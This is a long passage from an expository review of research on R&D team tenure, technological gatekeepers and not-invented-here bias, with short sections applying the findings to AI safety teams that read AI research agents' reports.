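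The performance ratings are also a problem, because managers considered a project's ability to cooperate with other parts of the organization among their criteria. A group that seldom spoke to marketing could have lost points for that alone. If so, part of the link between communication and performance comes from how the managers defined performance.

Katz and Allen also compared groups of different ages rather than following any group over time, so they could not observe a team becoming isolated and then getting worse. Poor performance may come first, since colleagues may lose interest in a project that is going badly. Successful projects might also finish early and release their staff, leaving the long-serving groups with the most stubborn problems. Katz warns about the lack of data over time, and he could not account for what phase each project was in. He did check whether the long-serving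 groups had quieter jobs. Their members rated the pace of change in their technology and their dependence on other departments as high as members of other groups did.

### Results from other laboratories

Katz and Allen describe three earlier studies that found that performance rises with team tenure and then falls. Shepard (1956) put the peak at about 16 months, Pelz and Andrews (1966) at four or five years, and Smith (1970), using 49 groups at an oil company's laboratory, at three to four years. These estimates differ widely, and Shepard's was based on few groups. It is also unclear how many of the groups in the three studies were project teams and how many were standing departments of specialists, whose members find it easier to keep up with their field because they work on more varied problems.

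The decline looked less general when Katz collected data elsewhere. In *Project Performance and the Influence of Group Longevity*, Katz (1982) reports early results for more than 200 groups in 12 organizations. About 50 of them had a mean tenure of more than five years, and many of these performed well, whereas none of the ten long-serving groups at the original laboratory had been above average.

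Katz (1983), in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses*, then analyzed 71 groups from ten corporations, each with members who reported to a single project manager. In 25 of the groups, members had averaged at least five years on the project. Many of these were as effective as the newer groups, and the scores covered much the same range. Unlike in the first study, however, senior managers rated each group against what they expected of it. If they expected less of long-serving groups, the ratings could have hidden a real decline.

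In the same data, the factors associated with good performance depended on how long a group had been together. Newer groups did better when they found their work challenging. Long-serving groups showed no such pattern, but they did better when their manager handled conflicts well, monitored progress and insisted on high standards. Katz infers that long-serving groups need more active management. Again, this was a comparison at one point in time, and members may think more highly of their manager because their group is successful.

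Katz's former co-author Allen also reported a failure to replicate, in *Project team aging* (1987). Some later research on R&D teams finds that moderately familiar teams innovate most, so the rise and fall may be real in some settings. Still, five years of tenure is a poor basis for assuming that a team is in decline.

Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure tenure. *Team tenure and team performance*, a meta-analysis by Gonzalez-Mulé, Cockburn and colleagues (2020), distinguishes additive tenure, which combines the members' individual tenures, from collective tenure, the time they have spent together. Katz described his measure as time spent together but calculated it by averaging individual tenures. If one engineer has been on a project for 21 years and four others joined her a year ago, their average tenure is five years, so they would count as a long-serving group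 although they have worked together for only one. Gonzalez-Mulé and colleagues found that additive tenure was the more important predictor of performance. They also found that additive tenure operates through what the team knows and how it thinks, while collective tenure operates through motivation and feeling.

Tenure may affect psychological safety differently from how it affects communication. Psychological safety means that members can admit mistakes or raise doubts without fear. *Nonlinear effects of team tenure on team psychological safety climate* (2016), a study of 115 R&D teams, started from theories in which new and long-serving teams feel safer than those in between. A long-serving team might therefore hear less from outside but be more open about its own errors.

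### Young teams in a fast-changing field

None of these studies included AI safety researchers, and many safety teams are too young for the main finding to apply to them. A team formed two years ago cannot have a mean tenure of five years. It would be in or near its best period by the original figures, so long shared tenure could not explain any underuse of outside findings. A team only a few months old would have the problems of the newest groups, whose members were still learning to work together.

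The five-year boundary may not suit safety research. Katz and Allen chose it partly because people commonly estimated the half-life of technical information at about five years. Knowledge of AI systems probably goes out of date faster, so isolation could begin to hurt a safety team sooner, though nobody has measured when. Katz expected isolation to do more harm where technology changes quickly and the work is complex. He later suggested, in his 1982 account, that new technology and rapid growth can keep people interested in their work for longer. Fast change might therefore make a team less likely to become isolated but make isolation more harmful if it happens.

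Safety research probably has most in common with the research groups, for which outside contact seemed to matter most. The evidence on research groups is also the thinnest, because it comes from only six groups.

Counting conversations would be a poor way to measure isolation in safety research. The engineers at this laboratory needed conversation to understand technical documents, while scientists, as Katz notes, could rely more on published papers. Alignment researchers can follow outside work through papers and shared code, so a team that rarely talks to outsiders may still be well informed. An AI research agent would not have appeared in the 1980 data, since its findings can reach a team as files without any conversation. To repeat the study for such findings, a laboratory would have to record which reports each team opened, tested and used, and compare teams of different ages that had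 received reports of similar quality.

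## Gatekeepers who bring outside knowledge into laboratories

A team whose members rarely talk to outsiders can still keep up with outside work if one member, a gatekeeper, talks to outsiders on behalf of the rest. Allen, Katz's co-author on the tenure research, spent more than a decade studying gatekeepers in American R&D laboratories. He used the term for people who bring knowledge in, although in everyday speech a gatekeeper keeps people out. *Managing the Flow of Technology* (Allen, 1984), first published in 1977, summarizes this work.

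### Mapping who talks to whom

Allen identified gatekeepers by asking everyone in a laboratory which colleagues they discussed technical matters with at least once a week. Most people have a few such regular contacts, and a handful have many. In a 1969 article on two laboratories, Allen and Cohen reported that these "stars" either talked to outsiders more than their colleagues did or read more of the technical literature.

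Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize Allen's comparisons across more laboratories. The best-connected staff read significantly more refereed journals than their colleagues in nine of ten laboratories, and had significantly more regular outside contacts in all seven where he compared contacts. Gatekeepers were among the strongest technical performers but usually worked at the first level of supervision or below.

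A gatekeeper needs local contacts as well as outside ones. The slides give the example of visiting foreign engineers, who had many contacts abroad but knew too few people in the host country to pass much on. The people who linked a laboratory to foreign work were more often host-country nationals who had worked abroad and returned.

A gatekeeper first gathers and understands outside knowledge, then translates it into terms her colleagues can use. Translation is necessary because a group that works together develops its own vocabulary and way of framing problems. Two companies in the same industry may define the same problem so differently that an engineer at one has trouble using the other's solution, even if it is shared openly.

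### Which projects did better with a gatekeeper

In *External Communication and Project Performance* (1979; a version appeared in *Management Science* in 1980), Katz and Tushman tested whether gatekeepers help, using the conversation records and performance ratings from the laboratory in the original tenure study. They defined gatekeepers as people in the top fifth both for talking to others in their department and for talking to people outside the company. They required both because earlier research had found that people with many outside contacts were often isolated from their colleagues and often performed poorly.

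Twenty projects had a gatekeeper and 40 did not. Their average ratings were almost the same, at 4.70 and 4.53 on the seven-point scale, but this concealed opposite results for different types of project:

| Type of project | Projects with a gatekeeper | Projects without | Correlation between having a gatekeeper and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 9 | −0.47 |
| Development | 8 | 15 | 0.51 |
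| Technical service | 7 | 16 | No significant difference |

Development projects with a gatekeeper scored about one standard deviation higher than those without, while research projects with a gatekeeper scored about one standard deviation lower. If gatekeepers mattered equally for all three types of project, chance would produce differences this large only about one time in 80. The research finding is weaker on its own, because with 14 projects, a correlation of 0.47 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 11.

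Katz and Tushman attribute the difference to language. Scientists who study the physics of glass share concepts and methods with scientists elsewhere, so they can talk directly, and going through a colleague only adds a step. Engineers developing a new product define their problems around their own company's technology and interests, so an outsider's advice needs more translation.

The conversation records partly support this. In research projects, more conversation with people outside the company correlated with better performance whether or not the project had a gatekeeper (0.53 and 0.46). In development projects, it correlated with worse performance without a gatekeeper (−0.45) and better performance with one (0.31). Technical service projects showed a similar but weaker contrast (−0.19 and 0.31).

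When Katz and Tushman left out the gatekeepers' own conversations, the positive correlations rose to 0.55 for the eight development projects and 0.64 for the seven technical service projects. With so few projects, correlations that large would occur by chance about one time in six and one time in eight, respectively. From this limited evidence, they infer that gatekeepers also coach their colleagues in dealing with outsiders, which would make a team less dependent on its gatekeeper.

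Supervising a project did not by itself make someone a useful link. Fifteen of the 20 gatekeepers were also project supervisors, but where the supervisor was not a gatekeeper, development and technical service projects had lower ratings the more the supervisor talked to outsiders. One reason could be that supervisors of struggling projects call around for help. In *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics*, a companion paper on the same laboratory, Katz and Tushman (1979) acknowledge that correlations cannot show whether communication improves performance or the reverse, and they expect that both happen.

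The companion paper also measured how evenly a project's members shared its outside conversations. Research projects did better when everyone talked to outside professionals, while technical service projects did better when a few people did most of the talking. The second result is puzzling because technical service projects gained nothing from having a gatekeeper. Katz and Tushman suggest that senior managers may bring in the outside knowledge for these projects, because the technology is mature and changes slowly. A gatekeeper also would not make up for a development project losing touch with marketing and manufacturing, since development projects did better when many members took part in those conversations.

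Gatekeepers could help a team understand outside work by translating it. They could also reduce not-invented-here resistance by vouching for a result that colleagues would distrust if it came directly from a stranger. Katz and Tushman did not record which outside ideas the projects accepted, so they could not separate the two effects. Their results for research projects fit translation better, because researchers also have a group reputation to defend, and gatekeepers should have helped them too if vouching were the main benefit.

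### Long-serving groups and appointed gatekeepers

Katz and Allen noted that none of the five longest-serving development groups had a gatekeeper. This might help to explain why long-serving groups did worse, but five groups are too few to show much. Eight of the 23 development projects had a gatekeeper, so five projects picked at random would all lack one about 9% of the time. The observation is also partly circular, because long-serving groups talked less and gatekeepers are by definition the people who talk most.

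In *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major R&D Facility*, Katz and Tushman (1980) found that, within each type of project, groups with and without a gatekeeper did not differ significantly in how long their members had been in the group. Long service might still produce more gatekeepers, because it takes time to get to know enough colleagues. Every gatekeeper at the laboratory had been in the same project group for almost two years or more.

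Some laboratories have tried to appoint gatekeepers. Katz and Tushman doubt that management can order someone to take an interest in outside technology. They also warn that a formal role may discourage the conversations it is meant to promote, since engineers need to feel they can bring mistakes and half-formed questions to a gatekeeper without being judged. They think it more promising to find people who already follow outside work and seat them where colleagues can easily talk to them.

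Their doubts fit the results of a later attempt. Nochur and Allen (1992), in *Do nominated boundary spanners become effective technological gatekeepers?*, studied a major company that had appointed technical staff to bring technologies from its corporate research center into its operating units. The appointees had more contact with the center than others did and were more likely to adopt its technologies themselves. But they were not effective at getting those technologies to their colleagues.

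### When searching became easy

Allen did his research when finding outside information was slow and difficult. The web might have made gatekeepers unnecessary, since every engineer can now search it. *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D; reconsidering the technological gatekeeper*, by Whelan, Teigland and colleagues, starts from this idea. In early 2008 they studied 76 R&D staff at the Irish site of an American medical device company, mapping conversations much as Allen had and interviewing 11 people.

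Whelan and colleagues found only four gatekeepers, about 6% of the staff they classified, whereas Allen had reported almost 20%. Another ten people were well connected only to outside sources, and ten more only to colleagues. They conclude that the role has split in two because there is now too much information for one person to both search and pass on.

The web may not be the reason, however. Katz and Tushman's study, done long before the web existed, used a similar definition, and its figures imply 20 gatekeepers among 345 professionals, which is also about 6%. Gatekeepers may always have been rare in some laboratories. The Irish study is more useful for showing how two people can share the role.

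The people who searched outside the company had deep knowledge of a narrow field, which they needed to tell whether something was new. Nearly four in five searched the web every day, while only about one in five consulted an outside colleague daily. One of them said she had to spend so much time searching, on top of her normal work, that she talked less to people inside the company. When she found something she could not use herself, she told a colleague who knew what everyone was working on.

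Such a colleague can see uses that the specialist misses. One technician tried to make more flexible catheters from a disposable plastic used in toothpaste containers, but none of the prototypes worked. A well-connected colleague with broad knowledge noticed an unusual technique behind one of them. The team applied the technique to crimping stents, the small tubes that hold blood vessels open, which led to a patent application.

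Many staff set their email to show only the first two or three lines of a message, and were likely to delete it if those lines did not interest them. Anyone passing on a finding therefore had to explain in those lines why it mattered to that particular reader. If the finding did matter, the two would meet to work out how to use it, because technical discussion by email was cumbersome.

### Shepherds

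Splitting the gatekeeper's role between people creates a handover in which an idea can get lost. In *Making a marriage of materials* (2017), Ter Wal, Criscuolo and Salter used interviews and a large survey of R&D scientists and engineers to study whether people should specialize in one part of absorbing outside knowledge or work on several. They suggest that searching outside is worth more when the same person also helps to assimilate what she finds. Their full title contrasts gatekeepers with "shepherds", who stay with an outside idea until the organization uses it. An Imperial College London article about this research warns that knowledge is most likely to be lost if the people who find it merely introduce it and move on.

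This seems to conflict with the Irish case, in which specialists routinely handed their findings to someone else. But Whelan and colleagues did not measure how many findings the company used, so some may well have gone unused after the handover. It may also be enough for someone other than the finder to take responsibility for the idea. Shepherding also carries a risk, because someone who has championed an outside method for months may come to regard it as her own, and ownership bias could then keep her from dropping it when the tests go badly.

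### Who could do this for AI agents' findings

None of these studies involved findings from an AI system, and their implications depend on the kind of team. On this evidence, alignment researchers should read an agent's reports themselves, because their work is closest to that of the research projects. A team making a company's production model safer has more local constraints, such as its training system and deadlines, and may gain more from a gatekeeper who understands these constraints and the agent's experiments. Research teams may also need a gatekeeper if agents produce more reports than each researcher can read.

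A researcher in this role could rerun an important experiment, explain it in terms of her colleagues' projects, and keep working on it until they had tried it. But Nochur and Allen's results suggest that appointing her may produce only one well-informed person. She would also need time for the work, and if she spent most of that time on the agent's output, she could end up like the isolated people who have many outside contacts but little influence on their colleagues.

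An AI system could take over much of the searching by going through every report and log and writing a different summary for each researcher. However, it could pass on errors in the reports, or summarize a report correctly but leave out something valuable. A summary of the catheter experiments might have said, accurately, that the plastic did not work, and nobody would have learned of the technique.

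An AI system and a researcher could share the job. The system would select reports, and the researcher would read those in full before taking them to the colleagues who could use them. This resembles the division of labor at the Irish site. The researcher would still depend on what the system selects, so she would need to be able to search the reports it left out.

Any gatekeeper, human or AI, also filters what reaches the team. The people in Allen's studies did not pass on everything they found, and their colleagues would not have wanted them to. *Bridging the Gap* (Tartari, Ter Wal and colleagues, 2024) studies people with contacts in both industry and academia, and argues that many of them pass up opportunities their position gives them. If a team's only gatekeeper has a low opinion of AI-generated research, her colleagues may never learn what she has rejected. If she leaves, the team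 loses both her knowledge of the agent's work and her connections with colleagues, which a successor might need a year or two to build.

A second gatekeeper would reduce these risks, but only if the two don't overlook the same things. Two researchers trained in the same team may well miss the same reports, and so may two copies of the same AI model. A laboratory could estimate how many useful reports its gatekeeper misses by having someone from another team read a random sample of those the gatekeeper set aside. Suppose the gatekeeper passes on 50 reports out of 1,000, and the other reader finds two useful ones in a sample of 100 from the remaining 950. That would suggest that the gatekeeper missed about 19 useful reports, although the true number could be several times higher or lower because the estimate rests on only two.

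## Surveys and company records on the attitude, its cost and its remedies

A gatekeeper's opinion of outside work partly determines what she passes on, and records of who talked to whom cannot show that opinion. Later researchers therefore asked people directly about their attitude toward outside work and compared the answers with how much outside knowledge those people used. Others looked for signs of resistance in patents and in which suggestions organizations adopted.

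### Four ways to measure the attitude

The most obvious method is to have employees rate how far they agree with statements about outside knowledge. According to Hussinger and Wastyn, Mehrwald surveyed 51 R&D managers and 89 scientists at 53 large German companies for a 1999 study, and later researchers borrowed some of his statements. Such self-reports are easy to collect, but people may present themselves as more open than they are, and some tend to agree with any statement.

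Two Danish studies relied instead on managers' reports about their staff in general, using two or three statements. This avoids the problem of employees wanting to look good. But a manager will mostly notice open refusals and miss the engineer who never considers an outside option. She may also mistake a sound objection to her own proposal for bias.

Hannen and colleagues asked people to place the information they had received from a project partner between opposites such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" or "detailed" and "superficial". Because there is no statement to agree with, a tendency to agree doesn't bias the answers. But the ratings don't account for how good the information was. If a partner's data really were superficial, an unbiased engineer who said so would be counted as showing not-invented-here resistance.

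The implicit association test infers attitudes from reaction times. An engineer might sort terms from management and mechanical engineering, mixed with pleasant and unpleasant words, by pressing one of two keys as fast as she can. If she is quicker when management terms share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, the test scores her as having a negative attitude toward management knowledge. Antons and colleagues developed a test of this type and a matching questionnaire in four studies with 1,238 people. The test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but other factors, such as how familiar the words are, can also affect reaction times. Janse van Rensburg, De Kock and Derous (2019) note in *'Going implicit'*, a review of implicit tests at work, that researchers still know relatively little about how well the tests predict behavior there.

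The methods agree only in part. When Hannen and colleagues checked their word pairs on attitudes toward management and mechanical engineering, the ratings correlated at 0.44 with the implicit test and at about 0.6 with two other questionnaires. More importantly, all four methods measure how favorably someone views outside knowledge, not whether the evidence justifies that view. An engineer may think poorly of outside proposals because most of those she has tried did not work.

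### Mostly favorable attitudes

On seven-point scales, where higher scores mean a more negative attitude toward outside knowledge, the averages are surprisingly low. Hannen and colleagues found a mean of 2.23 in their survey, and they list means of 2.8 for Danish manufacturers and 3.3 for the professors whom Große Kathöfer and Leker studied. All three means are on the favorable side of the midpoint, but the small differences between them mean little because the scales differ. In Hannen and colleagues' survey, about one in ten respondents (56 of 565) showed strong resistance, with ratings well above neutral.

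### Thirteen remedies in use

Hannen and colleagues also interviewed 32 R&D professionals and held three six-hour meetings with senior R&D managers from six large German companies. Every interviewee remembered at least one case in which not-invented-here resistance had hurt the organization, for instance by delaying a project or getting it canceled. This does not show how common such cases are, because the interviewers asked for them, and nobody checked whether bias was the cause. The interviews are more useful as a list of what companies try:

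| Remedy | What companies did | Interviews (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Held frequent meetings or joint training | 32 |
| Innovation climate | Encouraged openness to new ideas | 27 |
| Goal setting | Gave each partner clear, separate tasks | 25 |
| Persuasion | Used arguments and success stories | 24 |
| Performance management | Used incentives or authority | 18 |
| Outside individuals | Had people from outside the project review it | 14 |
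| Checklists | Set procedures for selecting ideas | 13 |
| Boundary spanners | Appointed mediators to promote outside knowledge | 12 |
| Open innovation practices | Ran competitions or posted problems publicly | 10 |
| Staff rotation | Changed the team for each project | 9 |
| Education | Taught staff about the bias | 8 |
| Social learning | Held up successful teams as role models | 7 |
| Information control | Limited or delayed details about the source | 5 |

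Meetings were the only remedy that every company used, and Hannen and colleagues report that people often considered them fairly superficial. The counts show only which remedies companies had tried, so a widely used one may still have no effect.

Most of the 13 remedies aim to change the attitude, which takes time. Hannen and colleagues class only three (outside reviewers, mediators and information control) as indirect, meaning they try to keep the attitude from affecting decisions. Few remedies help when someone fails to notice an outside idea at all, although Hannen and colleagues expect much of the harm to occur at that stage.

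Information control, the rarest remedy, most resembles source blinding. One interviewee described holding back some details about a new idea until a late stage if its source was likely to cause conflict. This lets colleagues consider the idea, but it can also deprive them of information they need, such as how often the source has been wrong.

### A survey of 565 projects

In 2016 Hannen and colleagues emailed 5,000 R&D professionals who had submitted solutions to other organizations' technical problems through an intermediary company. Each respondent picked a recent project with an outside partner and answered questions about it. The response rate was 12%, and 565 projects had usable data.

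Respondents also reported how much of the partner's information they had absorbed, for example by adopting it readily or changing how they worked, and rated the project on schedule, budget and client satisfaction. The worse they thought of the information, the less they absorbed (a correlation of −0.37) and the lower they rated the project (−0.28). The attitude accounted for about 14% of the variation in absorption and 8% in project success.

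Not-invented-here resistance would produce these correlations, but so would poor information from partners. Sensible engineers would rate such information low and use little of it, and the project might still suffer. The same person also gave all the answers, so someone disappointed by a project may have rated the partner more harshly in hindsight.

Hannen and colleagues' model gives some reason to take these alternatives seriously. In it, absorption explains only about a quarter of the link between the attitude and project success (0.077 of 0.298). It should explain most of the link if the attitude hurt projects mainly by leaving good knowledge unused. The rest could come from friction with the partner, or from partners who were not very good.

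The survey may also understate the problem. The respondents had offered solutions to other organizations, so they probably valued outside knowledge more than most engineers do. All their projects had an outside partner, so teams that refused to work with one would not appear in the data.

Hannen and colleagues report a 6.12% drop in absorption, but they describe it in one place as the drop for each standard deviation of the attitude and in another as the drop for each point on the seven-point scale. The first description matches their tables. They standardized the attitude score before the analysis, so its coefficient of −0.338 is the change in absorption for one standard deviation, or 1.10 points. Dividing 0.338 by the average absorption score of 5.52 gives 6.12%.

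Even that is probably a little too high, because they seem to have standardized the absorption score as well. The model's constant, which is the predicted score for a baseline respondent, is −0.56, but the lowest possible score on the original scale is 1. If they did standardize it, the drop is 0.338 standard deviations. One standard deviation is 0.89 points, so the drop is 0.30 points, or 5.4% of the average, and about 5% for each full point of attitude. These figures describe a small shift in how people rated their own behavior, and don't mean that people used 5% fewer outside ideas.

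### Seeing the partner's point of view

Hannen and colleagues chose perspective taking from a list of 23 techniques for reducing bias in decisions. Perspective taking means trying to see a matter from someone else's point of view. Respondents rated how far four statements applied to them, such as that they had regularly tried to understand the partner's viewpoints.

The link between a negative attitude and low absorption was weaker among people who did more perspective taking. The coefficient was −0.43 for people one standard deviation below average and −0.25 for those one standard deviation above. The resulting benefit for project success is less certain, because its confidence interval (0.0004 to 0.0389) barely excludes zero.

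Hannen and colleagues' coefficients support a more modest claim than their conclusion that perspective taking brings people with the attitude up to a level comparable to people without it. Someone one standard deviation above average on both the negative attitude and perspective taking has almost exactly average predicted absorption (−0.338 + 0.256 + 0.090 = 0.008). Someone equally given to perspective taking but with a favorable attitude, one standard deviation below average on the negative attitude, is predicted to score about half a standard deviation higher (0.338 + 0.256 − 0.090 = 0.504).

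A bigger limitation is that Hannen and colleagues measured perspective taking but did not train or instruct anyone to do it. Working closely with a partner's material may lead people to understand the partner better, instead of the other way around. The questions also overlap, because the absorption scale includes making sure to understand everything the partner explained. But perspective taking correlated at only −0.09 with the negative attitude, so it was not just another sign of liking the partner.

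Experiments on related problems offer some support. Hannen and colleagues cite one in which mixed groups benefited from their diversity only when experimenters told members to take each other's perspectives. They suggest that companies routinely ask how an outside solution came about, what its provider would see as its main selling point, and why the provider shared it and thought it valuable.

How a solution came about is also the most useful question to ask about an AI research agent's report. To answer it, an alignment researcher would read the agent's logs, and she might find that the work was more careful than it appeared from the summary or that it contained a serious mistake. The questions about the provider's motives make less sense for an agent, although they could apply to the people who set its task.

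### Culture, training and newcomers

Hannen and colleagues summarize three earlier studies of remedies. Herzog and Leker (2010) compared 109 employees in three business units of a multinational chemical company. The mean attitude score was 2.42 in an open innovation culture and 3.7 in a closed one, a gap of more than one standard deviation. But with only three units, almost any other difference between them could explain the gap, including the quality of the outside ideas they received. A unit may also have become open because its staff already liked working with outsiders.

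Burcharth and colleagues (2014) surveyed 331 Danish manufacturers. Firms whose employees thought less of outside knowledge were slower to adopt practices for bringing it in. This link was weaker in firms that offered professional training or training in creativity and innovation. Professional training was also associated with a very slightly better attitude (its correlation with negative attitudes was −0.127, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation). Firms that train their staff more may differ in other ways, such as having more money to try outside ideas.

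In Burcharth and Fosfuri's (2015) study of 169 Danish firms, a strong company culture for newcomers went with more resistance. Hannen and colleagues suggest that companies keep their programs for newcomers, which have other benefits, but design them so that newcomers also learn to value outsiders' work. The suggestion is sensible, though the study compared existing programs and did not test a new one. There is even less evidence for staff rotation, and Katz's finding that newcomers to long-serving groups talked roughly as little as the veterans did gives some reason to doubt that it works.

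Weissenberger-Eibl and Hampel (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, examined four cases in which a German automotive company tried to use ideas from its open innovation platform, including a trip planner for electric cars and a chip for cashless parking. They chose two successes and two failures. They concluded that project teams had to put in extra effort to win over influential colleagues and change negative attitudes. However, the interviewees had recently finished the projects and knew how they had ended, which could have influenced their explanations.

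Weissenberger-Eibl and Hampel also cite a study of 121 large American and European firms in which closed innovation projects succeeded more often than open ones. A preference for in-house work may therefore be partly realistic, and a remedy that gets people to accept more outside ideas will not necessarily improve results.

### Patents from company towns

Patents cite earlier inventions, so they offer evidence that does not depend on what people say about themselves. In *Not Invented Here?* (2009), the economists Agrawal, Cockburn and Rosell studied patents from 72 highly inventive North American urban areas, issued from 1985 to 1995. They classed 12 of these areas, including Rochester (Kodak) and Peoria (Caterpillar), as company towns, where one firm dominates invention. They expected resistance to outside knowledge to be strongest there.

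The study matched each company-town patent with one from elsewhere that was filed in the same year, covered a similar technology and came from a laboratory in the same size class. Large laboratories were those with at least 400 patents over the period.

| Share of citations | Company towns | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm's own patents, large laboratories | 28% | 22% |
| To patents new to the laboratory, large laboratories | 79% | 83% |
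| To the firm's own patents, small laboratories | 12% | 12% |
| To patents new to the laboratory, small laboratories | 91% | 89% |

Inventors at large laboratories in company towns drew more on their own firm's work and returned more often to patents they had used before. Inventors at small laboratories in the same towns did not, so a remote location alone does not make inventors inward-looking.

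Agrawal and colleagues say the causes are unclear. A firm's own patents may be the most relevant ones even within a narrow technology, and they are easier to learn about from colleagues. Some firms may have chosen an isolated location to keep their knowledge from competitors, accepting that they would learn less from others. The comparison would also miss any resistance that is equally strong in large firms everywhere.

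The loss of influence, if resistance caused it, appears to have been small. Patents from large company-town laboratories received about 8% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of an invention's influence. They received 1.8 times as many citations from their own firm, so the shortfall in citations from other firms was larger than 8%. Citations do not measure commercial value, however.

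Someone could count citations in AI safety papers in the same way, but would have to decide how to classify reports by AI agents. A report by a laboratory's own agent would count as in-house work, even if the researchers see it as coming from outside their group.

### Competitors and crowded suggestion boxes

The strength of resistance may depend on the source of the knowledge. In their 2011 working paper, Hussinger and Wastyn reported that firms resist only competitors' knowledge. In the abstract of the published version, they claim only that resistance is "more likely" with some sources than with others, so a remedy aimed only at competitors' knowledge could miss some of it.

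Organizations can neglect unfamiliar ideas without disliking them. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied organizations that invite suggestions from outsiders and then receive more than they can properly consider. They found that this "crowding", as they call it, makes organizations favor suggestions close to what they already know. According to an article on the study from the business school ESMT, the data tracked how organizations handled suggestions over time, an advantage over a single survey.

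Greve, who studies organizations, explains that crowding strengthens the existing penalty on distant ideas, so they must be exceptional to get used. Piezunka points out in INSEAD Knowledge that an open invitation can also leave a company with many ideas that are mostly unusable. A company that invites more suggestions to become more open can therefore become less open.

This looks like not-invented-here resistance but calls for a different remedy. People with 1,000 suggestions to read need fewer suggestions, better sorting or more readers, and teaching them to respect outsiders will not give them more time. The same problem could easily arise with AI research agents, which can write reports faster than a safety team can read them. A team short of time might choose the reports that use its own methods and terms and pass over a more original one, even if it had no prejudice against AI. It could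 set aside some reading time for unfamiliar reports, although none of these studies tested that.

### Remedies and causal evidence

None of the remedy studies assigned a remedy at random, so none can show that its remedy reduces not-invented-here resistance. Perspective taking is the best candidate for a trial, because it is cheap and experiments in related settings support it. Research on prejudice between groups of people also gives some support to contact, but it is unclear what would count as friendly contact with an AI system. The evidence for training and culture comes from comparing firms or business units that already differed.

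To isolate the effect of a suggestion's source, researchers need to keep its content the same. *"Optimal" Feedback Use in Crowdsourcing Contests* does this in a related setting. It considers how contestants use identical suggestions from the sponsor and from their peers, and argues that they use the sponsor's more. This preference need not be bias, since the sponsor presumably knows better than the peers what it wants.

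A laboratory could combine this approach with a test of a remedy. It could give its researchers the same AI-generated reports, some sound and some flawed according to held-out tests, and have a randomly chosen half of the researchers answer the perspective-taking questions before judging the reports. If that half accepted more of the sound reports than the other half did, but no more of the flawed ones, the questions would have improved their judgment. Accepting more of both might only mean that the questions had made them less critical.

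## When managers prefer outsiders' ideas to colleagues' ideas

Most remedies for not-invented-here bias push people to use more outside knowledge, which is the wrong correction for managers who already value outsiders' ideas more than their colleagues'. Menon and Pfeffer argue in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (2003) that this preference is widespread. American managers, for instance, ignored many of the ideas of W. Edwards Deming, an American expert on quality control, until Japanese companies adopted them. Anecdotes like this are easy to find for either bias, so Menon and Pfeffer's close studies of two companies are more informative.

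### A restaurant chain that bought its rival

Fresh Choice ran 51 salad buffet restaurants and competed in Seattle with Zoopa, a chain of four. Menon and Pfeffer began studying Fresh Choice in 1997, three months before it bought Zoopa. They were interested in how knowledge moves between companies in general and did not expect what they found.

While the two chains were competitors, Fresh Choice tried roasted chicken and pizza as Zoopa had, opened a restaurant with a similar open kitchen, and based a staff program largely on Zoopa's training materials. Its director of strategic planning told the board that buying Zoopa would also bring "intellectual capital". After the purchase, Fresh Choice gave Zoopa far more recipes than it took, resisted Zoopa's ideas for preparing food more consistently, and concentrated on cutting Zoopa's costs. Executives who had called Zoopa's people bright and creative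 now criticized how they ran their restaurants. All three Zoopa general managers who had joined Fresh Choice left within three months.

The Zoopa managers said that Fresh Choice had made them feel welcome and respected, so a badly handled merger seems an unlikely explanation. Another possible explanation is that Fresh Choice had already copied everything it wanted. Its executives also learned after the purchase that Zoopa had high food costs and threw a lot away. Fresh Choice had only recently recovered from heavy losses, so its lower opinion of Zoopa may have been partly justified.

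### A Xerox project and its outside competitor

In the mid-1990s, scientists at PARC, Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, began work on Documents.com, a web service that would print, summarize or translate a document for a fee per click. Xerox's hardware, sales and internet divisions all had reasons to see it as competition, and by 1999 the project had lost its funding. Meanwhile, outside companies had started to offer similar services. Xerox sent two managers to one of them, Impresse, to consider a partnership or a purchase, and the managers described Impresse as focused and elegant.

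No merger complicates the Xerox case, and Xerox clearly still had more to learn from its own project. However, it had better evidence in 1999 than when it first turned Documents.com down, because investors and competitors had since shown confidence in the market. PARC's chief scientist conceded that three years earlier it had not been clear that the idea was right. Xerox's managers may have responded to this evidence rather than to the source of the idea. The case may also be an unusually clear example, because the chief scientist suggested it after Menon and Pfeffer told him what they wanted to study.

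### Status and scrutiny

Menon and Pfeffer think that managers lose status when they learn from a colleague. Colleagues compete for the same promotions, so a manager who adopts a colleague's idea helps to confirm that the colleague is ahead, whereas adopting an idea from a competing company makes her look alert.

Menon and Pfeffer asked 110 MBA students to imagine running a hotel chain and evaluating two managers with similar results. One manager had adopted services from another hotel in the chain, and the other had adopted them from the chain's chief competitor. The students could give each manager a bonus of up to $100. They gave an average of $57.10 to the manager who had learned from the competitor and $42.31 to the one who had learned from a colleague. They also rated the manager who had learned from the competitor as more creative and competent, and were more inclined to promote him.

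If real bosses do the same, looking outside first is good for a manager's career, whatever she thinks of her colleagues' ideas. But each student evaluated both managers, which may have exaggerated the contrast. It may also be fair to give more credit for learning from a competitor, because a competitor has no reason to explain how anything works.

Menon and Pfeffer's other explanation is that people can scrutinize a colleague's work, including the drafts and failed attempts, but usually see only an outsider's finished product. Xerox managers called Documents.com an "ugly baby" because it had nonstandard code, a poor interface and no login names or passwords. One executive said that people who have worked with the same two scientists for years, and watched them "dream wild things", end up choosing the outsiders they know less about. Outside knowledge also seems more special because it is scarce,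 and people who have paid a lot for it want to believe it was worth the money.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers avoid a colleague's idea to protect their status, the company could let them share the credit for using it. If they have seen more of its flaws, their low opinion may be accurate. Their mistake is then to assume that the outside product has fewer flaws, which they could correct by inspecting it just as closely.

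Menon and Pfeffer also asked 42 experienced managers taking a business course how important various kinds of learning were to their organizations. Learning from outside averaged 4.3 on a five-point scale, and learning between departments averaged 3.9. This is weak evidence of a preference for outsiders' ideas, because the outside category included learning from customers, which few managers would call unimportant.

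### Experiments on internal and external rivals

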